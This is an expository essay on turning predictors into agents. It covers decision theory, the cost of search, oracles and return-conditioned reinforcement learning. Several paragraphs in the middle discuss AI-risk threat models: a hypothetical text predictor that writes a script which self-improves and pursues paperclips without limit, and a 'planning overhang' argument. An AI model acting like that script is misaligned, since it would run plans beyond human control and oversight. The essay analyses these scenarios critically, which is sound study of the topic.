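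The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Hudson also tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that deliberately rewarded steering. Ordinary training made the model more accurate about the actions it steered the user toward but less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. A predictor trained only on old records isn't rewarded for steering, but Hudson warns that it might still learn to steer if it can recognize that its forecasts influence events once it is deployed.

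Giving forecasters sound incentives doesn't make their conditional forecasts causal. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 and calls government by them "futarchy". In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objected that the markets' prices estimate the chance of a result if you observe a decision, which may differ from its chance if you make that decision.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment that Bolton Bailey ran on one of Dynomight's examples. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before trading ends, the organizer reveals which way coin B lands. The organizer then flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

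Before the reveal, traders priced B well above A, although A was the better coin to flip at that point. Their pricing was sensible because if B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and its buyers would get their money back, so only winning bets on B would count. Hanson agrees that the price was a bad guide to the decision, but blames the fact that new information arrived after traders set prices and then changed the decision. Hanson suggests deciding immediately after pricing, letting people with inside information trade, or making some decisions at random. That answers the coin example, but the first two remedies depend on the traders knowing whatever will influence the decision.

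### Newcomb's problem

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes decision markets as a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by whether learning of it would be good news about the outcome. Causal decision theory instead judges an action by what it would cause. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write both theories in the form of the wrapper's formula. The builder chooses between them, perhaps unknowingly, when writing the query. A wrapper that scores outcomes with P(o | a) follows evidential decision theory, and one that uses P(o | do(a)) follows causal decision theory.

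The best-known case in which they differ is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable forecaster has already predicted your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

Suppose the forecaster is right 99% of the time. An evidential wrapper counts its choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box:

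- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

It takes one box. A causal wrapper uses the same probability p that the million is there for both choices, because its choice can't change what is in the box. Taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both adds $1,000 whatever p is, so the causal wrapper takes both.

With these prizes, the evidential wrapper takes one box as long as the forecaster is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are fairly common, since employers try to predict whether employees will be trustworthy and parents try to predict what their children intend. An AI may be easier to predict than a person, because a forecaster could read its source code.

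Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of respondents favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one. They also describe a case that makes evidential decision theory look worse. A parasite makes people fond of cats and causes unpleasant symptoms. Petting a kitten is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but evidential decision theory advises against it because it is evidence of already being infected.

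The hospital wrapper mistakenly treats its own choices as evidence of severity, though only the doctors' choices were. Evidential reasoning alone doesn't lead to this mistake, since an evidential reasoner with an accurate model of itself would recognize the difference and treat everyone, just as a causal reasoner would. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the forecast is about the agent's own choice, so the correlation still holds when the agent makes it.

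Wrappers that learn from experience can end up following evidential decision theory even if nobody programmed them to. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent follows this theory if it picks whatever has worked well before. In a long series of Newcomb's problems with a reliable forecaster, the agent would earn far more in the rounds where it took one box, so it would learn to take one box.

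The query can also follow functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent considers what would follow if that function gave each possible output, including the effect on any forecaster who has worked out the same function. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, note that this theory agrees with evidential decision theory about Newcomb's problem. They think that evidential decision theory is flawed, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it.

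P(o | a) is also undefined when the predictor assigns zero probability to action a, because computing it means dividing by P(a), the probability that the wrapper takes that action. If the predictor assigns probability 1 to the wrapper choosing one box, then P(both boxes) is 0, and the wrapper has no forecast for taking both boxes to compare with the forecast for taking one. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the predictor to give every action a nonzero probability. A query with do(a) doesn't involve the division, but it needs a causal model that specifies what would follow from an action the wrapper is certain not to take.

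## Where the optimization is done

Even if a predictor answers every do(a) query correctly, the wrapper still has to decide which actions to ask about. A bakery that picks one of ten prices each morning for 20 days has 10²⁰ possible price plans, and a wrapper that scored a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years to score them all. Any agent that works in practice has to find good plans without evaluating most of the others. Whether its wrapper can be simple depends on how much of that search something else has already done.

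### Searching with nothing but forecasts

Uncertainty makes the search larger still, because each day's price can lead to many states of the shop, and each state may call for a different price the next day. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) showed that a program can choose well while sampling only a tiny share of these futures. The program has access only to a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state.

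Starting from the current state, the program tries each of the k actions C times. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps. Then it works backward from the deepest states, averaging the C results for each action and using the best average as the value of each state. Finally, it takes the action with the best average from the current state.

With two actions and three samples of each, every state has six successors, so the tree has 6 states at the first level, 36 at the second and 216 at the third. With k actions, C samples of each and H levels, the amount of computation grows as (kC)^H. This doesn't depend on the number of states in the world, so the program can plan for a shop with infinitely many possible states. The choice of action depends only on average value, which a few samples can estimate well even though they may give a poor picture of everything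 that could happen next.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the horizon H. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formulas in the proof require 79 steps of look-ahead and about 55 billion samples of each action at every state, or roughly 10⁸⁷⁰ samples in total. Kearns and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the computation, such as sampling less at deeper levels, merging identical states, and starting from a rough estimate of how good the final states are. The first reduces the running time to its square root, which is still about 10⁴³⁵ in this example.

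They also prove that no search can avoid exponential growth in every case if it can only query a simulator. Their proof uses a decision tree with two branches at each step and a reward at one randomly chosen endpoint, which works like a combination lock. A lock with 20 digits has 10²⁰ combinations, and for all but one of them the correct forecast is that the lock stays shut. Each forecast rules out a single combination, so a wrapper has to ask about half of them on average. (A predictor that always answered "shut" would be wrong about just one combination, and useless to anyone who wanted the lock open.)

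Most problems are easier than this. For example, a lock that clicks at each correct digit takes at most 200 queries to open, ten for each digit. The proof also assumes that the wrapper can't inspect the simulator's code, which might contain the combination.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's page about the orthogonality thesis, a reader asks whether the thesis allows an arbitrarily dumb search with arbitrarily large computing power. If it does, the loop over all plans shows that an agent for any computable objective can exist. Yudkowsky replies with a stricter test, which exhaustive search would fail badly. The agent must want only paperclips and think, say, 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources.

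### Counting selection in bits

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a way to measure how selective a result is. The method ranks all possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and counts how many times the whole set must be halved to get down to that fraction. That count is the measure in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the result is worth two bits. The same calculation works for plans.

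Picking the best of 10²⁰ price plans takes log₂(10²⁰), or about 66 bits. A wrapper that draws 1,000 plans at random and keeps the best gets about 10 bits, because the best of 1,000 draws typically falls in about the top thousandth. Each further bit requires doubling the number of draws, so a million draws give about 20 bits and a billion give about 30. If a wrapper scores only 1,000 candidates and the best plan is among them, the other 56 bits must have come from whatever proposed the candidates, which must have made that plan about 10¹⁷ times as likely as a random draw would.

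An agent often doesn't need the best option. If one price plan in a thousand is good enough, a few thousand random draws will very probably include one. The robot arm that Li and colleagues tested needed even less search, since choosing one of 12 recorded motions contributes at most 3.6 bits of optimization. The people who made the recordings had already supplied motions worth choosing from.

Bits don't measure how many trials a search takes, as commenters on the 2008 post objected. Opening either lock is worth 66 bits, but the silent lock takes about 10²⁰ queries and the clicking lock at most 200. Yudkowsky replied to a similar comment that one kind of search might bog down where another would succeed immediately. The number of bits also depends on what counts as a random choice. A baker who considers only sensible prices starts with a shorter list and needs fewer bits to reach the same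 plan.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, worked out exactly how a good proposer reduces the cost of search. In their method, the proposer assigns a probability to every sequence of actions. The program examines partial plans in order of their length divided by their probability, starting with the lowest. (Going by probability alone can fail, because the program may follow one endless branch and never come back.) Orseau and colleagues prove that the number of partial plans it examines before it finds a solution is at most

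length of the solution ÷ probability the proposer gives it

Suppose a solution has 20 steps with ten options at each, and the proposer gives the right action a probability of 0.5 every time. The limit is then a little over 20 million partial plans. If the probability is 0.9 instead, the limit falls below 200. Identifying the solution among all possible plans takes about 66 bits. The first proposer supplies 46 of these and leaves 20 to the search, while the second leaves only 3.

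Orseau and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, using a neural network to propose actions. The method was competitive with one of the best general-purpose planning programs of the time. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the same guarantee to language models. There, the program searches over intermediate "thoughts" toward a solution instead of actions, and it can query the model only a limited number of times. Proposals can also come from a model that has learned which actions tend to come before success.

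### How the search affects the answer

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* uses the Rubik's Cube to show that perfect prediction can leave most of the work undone. The cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ positions, and the shortest solution is hard to find because nobody has a perfect way to tell how many moves apart two positions are, so a search can't reliably detect whether a turn has brought it closer. Yudkowsky adds that no human brain can find 20-move solutions with its native planning abilities. People found them by studying the puzzle's structure and then writing a program that searches differently. This suggests that Karnofsky's program, which relied on human-level prediction, would also need to be able to invent new search methods.

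Road maps are easier because the straight-line distance to the destination gives a rough measure of progress. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, extends whichever partial route has the lowest total of the distance covered so far and the estimated distance left. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. To save time, a programmer can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by a number such as 1.5. The search then heads more directly for the destination, but its route may be up to 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

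Two wrappers with the same predictor and the same objective can therefore produce different plans. Yudkowsky expects the answers of any system that solves hard, general problems to be a "cross-product" of the utility function and everything else about the algorithm that makes some answers easier to find than others. If so, an agent given a new objective will pursue it in whatever ways its search finds easily.

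*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) measured one part of this effect by giving several game-playing programs the same neural networks and varying only the rule for directing the search. In chess and in Go on a small board, the programs differed in strength at the same search budget. PUCT, the rule that AlphaZero-style programs normally use, did worst in almost every comparison. The experiment doesn't show whether different rules also lead to different kinds of plan.

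### What search adds to a learned model

Board games are the best place to measure how much of an agent's ability comes from search, because the rules determine the result of every move exactly. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, has one neural network that assigns probabilities to moves and estimates who will win. Its search repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and updates the average estimate for each move that led there.

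*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports the program's Elo ratings with and without this search. A 200-point lead in Elo corresponds to winning 75% of games. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the program was rated 5,185.

Search contributed to the network's 3,055 points as well as to the remaining 2,130. During training, the program chose its moves by searching, and Silver and colleagues adjusted the network to match the results. The network's outputs therefore reflected what millions of earlier searches had found. Without searching, it was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which did search and had a rating of 3,144.

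More recent chess programs also show that training can move ability from the search into the model. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on game positions written as text. The model lists the legal moves, estimates the chance of winning after each one, and writes out the position that follows a move, so the search doesn't need a separate program for the rules. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network with only 6.3 million parameters by having it play against itself for two and a half days on eight graphics processors.

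| Searches per move | Schultz and colleagues | Braun |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,988 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | – | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | – | 3,251 |

The two columns use different rating methods, so only the changes within each column are comparable. A thousand searches per move add 1,267 points to Braun's model and 234 to the larger one. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that Schultz and colleagues took their training labels from Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches heavily before it rates a move. Stockfish had therefore done much of the search before their model played a game.

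In Braun's results, the first 100 searches add about 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 137. Returns also diminish in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025), where a chess model gains 203 points from looking three moves ahead instead of two, but only 55 from looking six ahead instead of five. At every depth tested, a smaller version of the model beats the larger one when it looks one move further ahead, so search can make up for a weaker model.

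The clearest sign of how much a proposer matters is a baseline that Schultz and colleagues included in their tournament. It ran 100 simulations per move, but treated all moves as equally promising and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. Its rating was 805, compared with 2,988 for their model with the same number of simulations. (The 805 is an extrapolation, since the weakest version of Stockfish in the tournament had a rating of 1,320.)

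All of these systems have a fixed objective of winning, so their move probabilities and win estimates would point a wrapper designed to lose as quickly as possible toward the wrong moves. Its builder could still reuse the predictions of what position follows from a move, but would need to train new move probabilities and value estimates or run a much larger search.

### Oracles that name plans

An owner who has forgotten a combination could ask an oracle "Would this combination open the lock?" or "Which combination opens the lock?" With the first question, the owner or a wrapper has to search for the combination. The answer to the second contains all 66 bits of selection, so the wrapper only has to enter the digits. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction for an agent that wants paperclips, which needs to know how many paperclips a given policy would produce and needs a way to search for a policy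 that would produce many.

An oracle that identifies good plans relies on search, which may happen during training or while the oracle composes its answer. Schultz and colleagues trained a version of their model to do the latter, using search trees written out as text. It learned to write a small tree of moves and replies before giving its answer. In one position, the model's first estimates favored a move that didn't win. After writing out the three best-looking lines one step further, it chose the only winning move. The model played better with larger trees, as an ordinary search does.

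Some searches are too hard for any oracle. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making a cryptographic hash of the state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. We couldn't figure out how to do this even if aliens offered to pay us.

If an oracle outputs plans, a simple wrapper can turn it into a capable agent almost by definition, because the oracle has already done the planning. If it only forecasts, a simple wrapper is enough only where good plans are common or something else proposes them. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argues that a planning oracle and an agent would be much more alike internally than externally, because building either one requires solving the same problems of modeling the world and finding good plans in it.

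A 2022 essay, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, bases an argument about risk on this. It describes a hypothetical text predictor with no wants, no memory between queries and about ten seconds' worth of thought per answer. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

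The script does hardly any search. It runs all of the model's ideas without scoring or comparing them, so the selection has to happen when the model suggests them. In the essay's worst case, copies of the script write improved versions of themselves until a large system of programs is pursuing paperclips without limit. The essay concludes that the danger comes from the ability to find extremely effective solutions. The agent only has to "pump the optimality machine", so a few badly written scripts can be enough.

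The essay's story gives some reasons for doubt. The user reads the script and doesn't run it, and the essay grants that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent were working to get the script run. So it matters whether anything carries out the plan. The model also guesses the wrong name for the command that calls it, and the essay admits that errors like this could crash the whole thing. The worst case requires the model's suggestions to keep working far outside its training data, which the story assumes.

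A critical comment on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* goes further, saying that the essay presents an intuition as if it were an argument and that the claim that agency is independent of optimization power is "clearly false" for any reasonable definitions of the two. The objection is fair for an agent that has to do its own searching, since its planner is part of what makes it an agent. It has less force against a script that takes its plans from an oracle. Optimality alone also has limits as an explanation. AlphaGo Zero's moves result from an enormous amount of optimization, but they are harmless because they can only place stones on a board.

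A related argument holds that good oracles create a "planning overhang". If language models become excellent at forecasting and planning while goal-directed agents remain weak, the first competent agent can query those models from the start. People would then miss the period in which agents are still clumsy enough to learn from safely. The name comes from "hardware overhang", the idea that computing power could accumulate before anyone writes the software to use it. Some people who accept the argument conclude that developers should work on agents sooner and on planning tools more slowly, so that the first agents have less planning ability to draw on.

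That conclusion depends on the two technologies developing separately. Developers now routinely run new language models as agents, which leaves less time for a gap to build up. People can query the planning models too, although human-level advice helps an agent that plans badly more than it helps a person who could already plan that well. The size of the jump also depends on what the oracles can do. An agent with access to a very good forecaster still has to search for its plans, and on a problem like the silent lock the forecaster would hardly help.

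## Choosing actions by conditioning on success

A wrapper can also get an action from a predictor without comparing options. It has the predictor predict which action people took in cases that turned out well, then takes that action. Most of the search happens before the wrapper runs, in the trial and error that produced the records of those cases.

A hypothetical ice cream van parks at either a school or the beach. In the past, its driver chose the school on 80% of days and the beach on 20%. The van sold out on 10% of the school days and 60% of the beach days, so every 100 days included 8 sell-outs at the school and 12 at the beach. Given that the van sold out, a model trained on these records assigns a probability of 60% to the beach and 40% to the school. If a wrapper picks locations with these probabilities, the van goes to the beach three times as often as it did under the driver, and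 sells out on 40% of days instead of 20%.

Going to the beach every day would be better still, at 60%. (This assumes that the records include everything the driver took into account, unlike the hospital's records, which left out severity.)

### From commands to the Decision Transformer

Reinforcement learning programs usually predict rewards and use the predictions to find good actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. The program receives a command such as "get this much reward within this much time" and outputs an action. Its training examples come from its own past behavior, because whatever it did between two moments demonstrates how to collect the reward it received in that time. Every pair of moments provides an example, so a run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million.

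Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed the same idea at about the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. A run that scores 12 points is a good example of how to score 12, even if the target was 100. Their program therefore acts with a target score, labels the run with the score it got, retrains on all the runs so far and then sets a higher target. It trains only on scores that have occurred, so reaching a higher score depends on the model generalizing. Kumar and colleagues reported that a significant gap remained between this method and the best reinforcement learning programs.

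Both of these programs practice as they learn. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a model only on existing recordings, using a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They turned each recording into a sequence that repeats three items:

return-to-go, state, action, return-to-go, state, action, …

The return-to-go is the total reward still to come in that recording. The network learns to predict each action from the items before it. A wrapper then gives the network a target return and the current state, carries out the predicted action, lowers the target by the reward received, and repeats. Chen and colleagues describe the target return as "a prompt for generation".

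In a small demonstration, the network was trained only on random walks around a graph, yet it produced shortest paths when the wrapper set the target return to the highest possible value. It roughly matched a leading value-based method on three of four Atari games, but on the fourth it scored 15 to the other method's 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On simulated walking robots it averaged 75, compared with 64 for the value-based method and 46 for plain imitation of the recordings.

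Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best recordings. With plenty of data, this often did about as well as the Decision Transformer, so a good part of the benefit may come just from ignoring bad examples. However, finding the right cutoff for which recordings to keep took test runs that a real user might not be able to do.

### The recorded policy, reweighted

Bayes' rule shows exactly which policy these models learn. Let β(a | s) be the behavior policy's probability of action a in situation s, and let g be the target return. The probability that the agent took a and then got g is β(a | s) × P(g | s, a). Dividing this by P(g | s), the overall chance of getting g, leaves the share of successful cases in which the agent took a:

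P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) ÷ P(g | s)

For the van at the beach, this is 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 0.6. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) describe the new policy as reweighting the recorded behavior by the distribution of future returns. An action that reaches the target twice as often as average becomes twice as common.

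An action that the recorded agent never took still has a probability of zero, however good it would have been. A common action can also remain more likely than a better one. If the driver had gone to the beach on only 10% of days, there would be 9 sell-outs at the school for every 6 at the beach, so even a wrapper that always took the model's most likely answer would go to the school. A wrapper that scores options compares only the chances of selling out, which are 60% at the beach and 10% at the school, so it goes to the beach whatever the driver used to do.

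### Returns that depend on luck

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far a return-conditioned policy can fall short of its target:

target return − average return achieved ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

- H is the horizon. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so the return is at most H.
- ε (epsilon) measures chance in the environment. At every step, the reward and the next state follow a fixed rule except with a probability of at most ε.
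- α (alpha) measures how well the recordings cover the target. From every starting state, at least a share α of them achieved exactly that return.

The result assumes unlimited data, a model that learns the probabilities perfectly, and, as in the Decision Transformer, a target return that decreases by each reward received.

The 1/α appears because conditioning on a rare return favors lucky recordings. If a surprise occurs in a fraction ε of all recordings, it can account for up to ε/α of those that reached the target. This can happen at any of the H steps, and each failure can reduce the reward by up to H, which gives the H². With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and 10 steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. With 100 steps, the bound is 120, which is uninformative because only 100 is available. If ε is zero, the policy hits its target exactly.

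The danger is easiest to see in a choice between two options that Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe. With ε = 0.1, option 1 always pays 0.9. Option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise pays nothing. The recorded agent chose each option half the time. A wrapper that wants the most it can get asks for a return of 1:

P(option 1 | return of 1) = 0.5 × 0 ÷ 0.05 = 0

P(option 2 | return of 1) = 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 1

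Option 1 always yields 0.9 and never exactly 1, so the model instead chooses a gamble that yields 0.1 on average. The recorded agent, which chose at random, averaged 0.5.

Conditioning on a return of 0.9 would fix this case, but in some cases no target return works well. Suppose option 1 returns 1 with probability 0.9, option 2 returns 1 with probability 0.1, and both otherwise return 0. If the recorded agent chose option 1 only 10% of the time, each option accounts for 9 returns of 1 in every 100 recordings. Conditioning on a return of 1 therefore chooses each option half the time, for an average return of 0.5, while always choosing option 1 would average 0.9. Conditioning on 0, the only other recorded return, would choose option 2 even more often.

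More data doesn't help, because the model's predictions are already correct. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove which outcomes a conditioned model can reliably reach. Knowing that the outcome occurred must reveal nothing about the environment's chance events beyond what the earlier states and actions reveal. Winning a bet on dice fails this test because it reveals how the dice fell, but placing the bet passes. They add that standard benchmarks had hidden the problem, since Atari games and simulated robots involve little or no chance.

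### Good plans that nobody recorded

Conditioning on success can also fail when the environment has no randomness. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, retold here as a game, a player first chooses room A or room B. Each press of the correct button earns a reward of 1 in room A and 0.5 in room B, and the first wrong press ends the rewards. The recorded player presses the correct button 10% of the time in room A and 50% of the time in room B.

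A player who always presses the right button earns twice as much in room A as in room B. But a return of 3 takes three correct presses in room A, a 1 in 1,000 chance, or six in room B, a 1 in 64 chance. Conditioning on 3 therefore favors room B, and so does conditioning on any other positive whole-number return that room B can produce. Only a return above H/2 favors room A, and the recorded player gets one at most about once in 10^(H/2) games. For a 20-step game, the model would need around 10 billion recordings.

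Dynamic programming needs far fewer recordings than return conditioning because it learns from single steps instead of whole recordings. It calculates the value of each state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows. Once it has records showing that pressing the right button in room A gives a reward of 1 and leaves the player in room A, it can calculate the total reward for a long series of presses.

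For the same reason, a return-conditioned model has trouble with stitching, which means combining the good parts of different recordings. Suppose the ice cream van moves at noon, and its afternoon takings don't depend on where it spent the morning.

| | Morning | Afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Market, €300 | School, €50 | €350 |
| Tuesday | Offices, €100 | Beach, €280 | €380 |

The best plan is the market followed by the beach, which earns €580. A model conditioned on €380 repeats Tuesday's actions. If the wrapper conditions on €580, the formula divides by zero, because no recorded day earned that much. A neural network will still output something, but nothing in its training makes that output correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching "the central limitation" of this family of methods.

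Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Free from Bellman Completeness* that the problem can remain even when the recordings include every action in every state and nothing happens by chance. They construct two environments with different rewards that produce the same list of states, actions and returns-to-go. A method that learns only from that list, and chooses actions based only on the current state and target, must fail in at least one of them.

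### A cautious way to improve

Conditioning on success doesn't generally find the best policy, although it can solve a different problem. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that when each recording either succeeds or fails, exact conditioning finds the policy with the largest estimated gain over the recorded policy, subject to a limit on how far the two may differ.

The measure of distance is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. For each action, divide the new probability by the old one, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the old policy. The van's new policy triples the probability of the beach and halves that of the school, so its distance from the driver's policy is

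0.2 × (3 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.5 − 1)² = 1

The data determine the limit, through what Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance of the success rates across actions, divided by the square of the average success rate:

[0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)²] ÷ 0.2² = 1

The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, so the relative improvement is also 1. Russo proves that these three quantities are equal at every state, if "improvement" means the gain from changing the choice at that state alone. The size of the policy change can't be negative, so the improvement can't be either, and exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. The proof assumes that the model's input includes everything the recorded agent based its choices on.

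This is consistent with the gamble, where conditioning cut the average payment from 0.5 to 0.1, because "success" there meant a return of exactly 1, and the rate of such returns rose from 5% to 10%. The average payment fell because that definition of success didn't match the objective. Russo gives a definition that does, which scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each recording a success with a probability equal to its return. Under this definition, option 1 succeeds 90% of the time and option 2 succeeds 10%, so the conditioned policy takes option 1 in 90% of cases and earns 0.82 on average.

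A return threshold can sometimes do better than this. Russo works through an example with 100 options, 99 of which are volatile and yield 0.5 on average, while one reliably yields about 0.9. Counting only fairly high returns as successes singles out the reliable option and speeds up learning. If the threshold is too high, though, it selects the volatile options, because only they ever yield that much.

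The safe version can be extremely slow. In another of Russo's examples, arm 1 of a gambling machine succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505, and the recorded agent pulls each half the time. Conditioning on success gives the arms probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505, so the success rate goes from 0.5 to

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005

That is 1% of the possible gain. A wrapper that knew the two success rates would choose arm 2 immediately.

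The new policy can serve as the behavior policy for another round. Each exact round multiplies the odds on arm 2 by 0.505 ÷ 0.495, or about 1.02. Getting from even odds to a 99% chance of pulling arm 2 requires odds of 99 to 1, which takes

ln 99 ÷ ln(0.505 ÷ 0.495) ≈ 230 rounds

Each round would normally also need new recordings made with the latest policy. With a finite number of recordings, a good action could disappear from the data by chance and never return. Russo leaves open whether repeated conditioning reaches the best policy, and notes that it could stall because nothing forces it to explore.

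Developers already use rounds like this to train language models. They have a model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that succeeded and train the model to imitate them. The method suits writing text because the environment adds no randomness, since the next state is the text so far plus whatever the model adds.

### Repairs

Conditioning only on what the agent controls removes the effect of luck. Paster and colleagues train one network to sort recordings into groups and a second to predict what the environment will do next from the group labels. Training pushes the first network toward labels that don't help with this prediction, so each group should contain wins and losses in their natural proportions. The program then replaces each recording's return with its group's average and conditions on that average.

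On the gambling task, where the best possible average is 1, this method scored 1.0 and ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02. It also raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048.

Yang and colleagues object that the model will blend two very different behaviors if they have the same average return. Their method conditions on a learned summary of the future, and training removes information about chance rewards and transitions from that summary. At run time, the program samples many summaries, estimates the average return for each and picks the highest. This handles an example where one action has a 1% chance of yielding a reward of 100 and another always yields 10. But the wrapper is searching again, and it needs value estimates made for a particular objective.

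*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses stitching by changing the target return. At each step, the simpler version of the method aims for the best return that any recording achieved from the current state. The paper proves that this does at least as well as ordinary return conditioning when nothing happens by chance. The simpler version would still repeat the van's Tuesday, because €380 is the best return on record from the start of the day.

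Their fuller version also changes the labels. Monday morning earned €300 and the best recorded afternoon earned €280, so Monday's return becomes €580. A model trained on the new labels chooses the market and then the beach. Liu and colleagues prove that, again assuming no chance events, H − 1 passes of relabeling are enough to find the best policy the recordings cover. Adding a reward to the best value available from the next state is also the basic step of dynamic programming, so this repair relies heavily on the method that conditioning was supposed to replace.

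Their experiments suggest that the borrowing matters. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a medium-sized maze using recordings of varied journeys. The Decision Transformer scored 0, the simpler version of the new method scored about 3, and adding values learned by dynamic programming raised the score to about 50.

Zhou and colleagues return to using a world model. Their program learns to predict the results of actions and to imitate the recorded behavior, then simulates new runs and keeps those that score higher than every real recording. A return-conditioned model trains on these runs. In a maze where the best recording scored 72, this method scored 92 and the Decision Transformer scored 57. On three robot-arm tasks where each recording showed only half the job, it succeeded 48% to 68% of the time, while the Decision Transformer never did. Zhou and colleagues leave environments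 with chance events as an open problem.

Conditioning has advantages over learning values. It uses ordinary supervised learning, which is more stable and easier to debug. Zhou and colleagues construct a series of problems in which a value network has to grow with the number of states while a return-conditioned network can stay small. The Decision Transformer also beat the value-based methods when Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared them on 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. Those demonstrations were already good, and conditioning tends to work best with good demonstrations.

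### Changing the objective

Unlike the candle shop's predictor, a return-conditioned model learns its objective during training. If the ice cream van's owner decides to save fuel instead of selling out, someone has to work out a fuel score for every recorded day and retrain the model. This doesn't require any new driving, but it is impossible if nobody wrote down the mileage. The recordings may also contain few economical days, because the driver wasn't trying to save fuel.

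Another option is to train one model to accept many kinds of command. Schmidhuber suggests extra inputs for a place to reach, or for any other property that a program can compute from the history. The same recorded day could then show how to sell out, how to use 12 liters of fuel and how to finish near the harbor. A new objective of a familiar kind would need no retraining. There are infinitely many such properties, however, so training can cover only some of them and the rest depend on generalization. (Language models, which accept goals stated in words, take this approach much further.)

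A model that generates whole recordings, including the states, doesn't need retraining for each new objective. The wrapper generates many possible days, scores them with any chosen objective, and copies the actions from one of the best. But this is random search again, with candidate actions drawn from the distribution of recorded behavior. Unless the wrapper averages over chance outcomes, it will pick days that scored well because of luck.

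The claim that conditioning works for any reward is therefore true only in a limited sense. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning finds the best policy if the environment is deterministic, data are unlimited, the wrapper conditions on the best possible return, and that return appears in a nonzero share of the recordings. The result holds for any reward function computable from the recordings. This supports the weakest reading of the claim, that a suitable agent can exist.

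It gives much less support to the claim that such an agent takes little effort to build, because rarer outcomes require more recordings. For the silent lock, recording random attempts until one succeeded would take as long as searching for the combination. Conditioning needs few recordings mainly when the recorded people were already achieving the goal fairly often. Their records contain many examples of how to sell things, but few if any of how to count the sand on Boracay.

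## Prompting a language model to act as an agent with a stated goal

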